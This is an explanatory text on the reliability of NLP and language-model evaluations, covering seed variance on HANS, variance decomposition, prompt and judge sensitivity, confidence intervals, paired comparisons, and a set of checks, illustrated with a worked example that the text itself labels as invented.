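*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 NLI pairs generated from 30 templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap gets the other half wrong.

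McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier on top. All the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI data. The table shows their accuracy on five types of HANS pair in which the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

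| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run (%) | Mean (%) | Highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
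| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

All the runs answered the same 1,000 pairs in each row, so the choice of items can't explain the differences between runs. Some of the 100 runs used the difference between subject and object fairly often, although BERT scored 0% on pairs like those in the first row in the original HANS paper. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from that score that BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI never uses the difference. The same conclusion about passives would have held up, since no run scored above 4% on them.

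Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, looked for the source of this variation. They trained several models ten times each and split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. If $C_i$ is 1 when a run gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ items

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

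The first part comes from individual answers that change between runs, and the second from answers that change together. The table gives the square root of each part for BERT, in percentage points.

| Test set | Total | Individual answers | Answers changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

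Nearly all the instability on the last two sets comes from groups of similar items. A run that gets one item from a template or rule right tends to get the others right too. The Hard part of SNLI, whose sentences people wrote individually, is much more stable. The overall instability on HANS looks small only because it is averaged over all 30 templates, most of which vary little, so researchers should report each type of item separately.

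Choosing a good checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) doesn't eliminate the variation between runs. Researchers usually choose the checkpoint with the best score on ordinary development data, but Zhou and colleagues found that this score had little correlation with many diagnostic scores. When they instead chose checkpoints using 80% of the numerical reasoning test, BERT's mean accuracy on the remaining 20% rose from 41.1% to 48.2%, but the standard deviation between runs was still 2.6 points.

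Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, repeated the pretraining as well. They trained five copies each of BERT-Base and BERT-Large and tested them for social stereotypes. The copies did about equally well on three ordinary tasks. On the religion items of one stereotype test, CrowS-Pairs, BERT-Base preferred the stereotyped sentence 68.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between copies. On religion in another test, StereoSet, its preference was 51.8%, close to the neutral 50%. Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their conclusions to the checkpoint they tested.

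### The equivalent for current language models

Most people who test a large language model don't train it, so their results vary with answer sampling, prompt wording, scoring method and model version rather than with the training run.

Sampling matters most on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of its tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth about 3 points. The 15-point figure may be the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't exceed about 9 points. Scores vary less on larger tests. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) ran each of its conditions five times, on about 300 questions per dataset, and found that standard deviations were mostly 2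 points or less.

The effect of prompt wording depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scored by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was only half a percentage point, so much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. In a human check of 50 questions from each of six datasets, 27% of the questions were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others.

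Using a model as the judge adds variation to the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions and found that models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons when the judge assessed correctness on SQuAD 2.0, but in none when it assessed open-ended dialogue. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculates that ignoring the choice of judge and the wording of prompts made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in his applications.

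Fine-tuning results still vary from run to run in large models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters and found that changing the random seed affected the results more than any change it tested in the data or training recipe. It estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition.

Developers can update a model without changing its name, so a report should give the exact version and the test date. Before judging whether two versions differ, researchers can compare two sets of answers from the same version, where any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a "null test".

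### How precise is the score?

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the 95% confidence interval is about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 60% accuracy, this gives ±5.5 points with 300 items and ±3.0 with 1,000.

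Edits of one original aren't independent items, because they share most of their text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every version wrong. If a test has $n$ edited items, with $m$ from each original, and the correlation between results on edits of the same original is $\rho$, the test is only as informative as $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent items.

| Test with 60% accuracy | Equivalent independent items | 95% interval (points) |
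|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated items | 300 | ±5.5 |
| 100 originals, 3 edits each, correlation 0.5 | 150 | ±7.8 |
| 100 originals, 3 edits each, correlation 1 | 100 | ±9.6 |

The correction can be large. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Researchers who estimate the interval by resampling should resample the originals, keeping each one together with all its edits.

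Researchers who compare two models should do so item by item. Suppose model A gets 180 of 300 items right and model B gets 198, a difference of 6 points. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the interval for the difference is about ±7.7 points, so the models could be equally good. But suppose B alone is right on 30 items, A alone is right on 12, and they agree on the rest. With $b = 30$ and $a = 12$, the standard error of the difference is

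$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{a+b}{n} - \left(\frac{b-a}{n}\right)^2\right)} \approx 2.1 \text{ points},$$

and the interval shrinks to ±4.2, which excludes zero. The items that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add noise.

Averaging several answers to each item reduces the noise further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant when only their average scores are compared. With item-by-item comparison and repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Repeated answers can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 164 problems. Other researchers can compare models item by item only if the results for each item are public, and Dhar and colleagues include publishing them among the remedies in their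 review.

### Seven checks and the errors they catch

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. The following checks catch the main errors, starting with how the set was built.

1. Name the adversary model and its version, and exclude or flag its score. This catches scores that are low because of selection. If the builders used several adversaries, as Phang and colleagues suggest, flag every one.
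2. Test models from other families. This catches a weakness of one model or family that researchers might mistake for a limit of language models in general.
3. Score an unselected sample beside the selected one, as M-GATE does. This catches the mistake of treating the failure rate on hard items as the rate on ordinary ones.
4. Have people answer the items, and audit the labels. This catches unfair questions and wrong answer keys.
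5. Run simple rules and models that see only part of the input. This catches artifacts.
6. After any fine-tuning, test on a second set for the same skill, built in a different way. This catches a model that has learned the first set's templates or editing rules.
7. Report performance on the original task before and after. This catches gains that come at the expense of what the model could already do.

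The result of the fourth check depends on who answers. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers scored 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the premise entailed the hypothesis (75%) or not (77%), while the models got nearly all of the entailment examples right and very few of the others. So the models' failures aren't explained by how hard the examples are for people.

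Items that every run gets wrong are a good place to start a label audit. All 100 BERT runs missed the same 526 of 9,815 MultiNLI examples. In one of these, the premise is that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The label is "entailment", although there is no report in the premise. The audit should also include a random sample, since a wrong label that the models have learned to reproduce won't show up as an error.

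An argument task shows why the fifth check is needed. A model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two extra assumptions makes the argument valid. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* describes a 2019 study by Niven and Kao in which BERT scored 77% on this task. It still scored 71% when it saw only the two assumptions. When Niven and Kao balanced the words that gave away the answer, such as "not", its accuracy fell to chance. The article also recommends shuffling the words of the input and replacing its nouns and verbs at random. If the score hardly changes, the model probably isn't using the word order or the content.

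McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen ran versions of the last two checks. They added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to MultiNLI's training data, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. To find out whether the models had just memorized the templates, they retrained them with some templates left out. BERT did well on some of the missing types but scored 0% on passives in which the premise entailed the hypothesis, probably because the passives left in its training data all had the opposite label. They also tested the models on another team's set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, which differed from HANS in vocabulary and sentence type. BERT improved greatly on the short sentences and modestly on the long ones. The added examples raised BERT's MultiNLI score slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but lowered the score of decomposable attention from 72.4% to 66.0%.

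### Checking an invented claim

In this invented example, a team announces, "Fine-tuning raised our model from 52% to 88% on negation." The team fine-tuned the model once, on 500 examples from an NLI set about negation, and tested it on 300 others, made by editing 100 originals three times each.

The gain is too large to be sampling error. Even if the three edits of each original counted as one item, the intervals would be about 42–62% before fine-tuning and 82–94% after. The checks help determine what the model gained.

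| Check | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fine-tuning five times | 85–90%: the procedure reliably raises the score | 55–90%: the 88% describes one good run |
| Adversary model | None: 52% is a fair starting score for this set | An earlier version of the same model: 52% is too low, so the gain is exaggerated |
| Other families, without fine-tuning | About 90%: the weakness is specific to this model or its training | About 50%: the items are hard for many models, or the labels are bad |
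| Unselected sentences with negation | From 60% to 86%: the failure was common and is now rarer | 95% both times: the model rarely failed on ordinary sentences, so the gain matters little there |
| People's agreement with the answer key | 96%: most of the original errors were real | 80%: the model may have learned the key's mistakes |
| A rule that only looks for "not" | 45%: this rule can't explain the score | 86%: the model may have learned little more than the rule |
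| Second negation set, built differently | From 54% to 83%: the model has probably learned something general about negation | From 54% to 56%: it has learned the first set |
| Original task | From 90% to 89%: the gain cost little | From 90% to 74%: the model lost much of its earlier skill, though other training settings might prevent this |

If an earlier version of the model was the adversary, almost any further training might raise the score. The team could measure this by fine-tuning another copy on 500 ordinary NLI examples. If that copy reached 61%, only 27 of the 36 points would come from using negation examples.

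Results may also fall between the two columns. If accuracy on the second set rose from 54% to 70%, the team could use controlled test sets like those of Rozen and colleagues, changing one feature at a time, to find out where the improvement stops. In the meantime, it could report:

> Fine-tuning on 500 examples from a negation set raised accuracy on the set's held-out items from 52% to an average of 87% over five runs (range 85–90%). On a second set, which other people wrote without our templates, accuracy rose from 54% to 70%. A rule that only looks for "not" scores 45% on the first set and 41% on the second. Accuracy on the original task fell from 90% to 89%.

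This supports the claim that the model handles negation better than before, including in sentences built differently. But the gain on the second set is less than half the gain on the first, so the 88% overstates how well the model handles negation in general.
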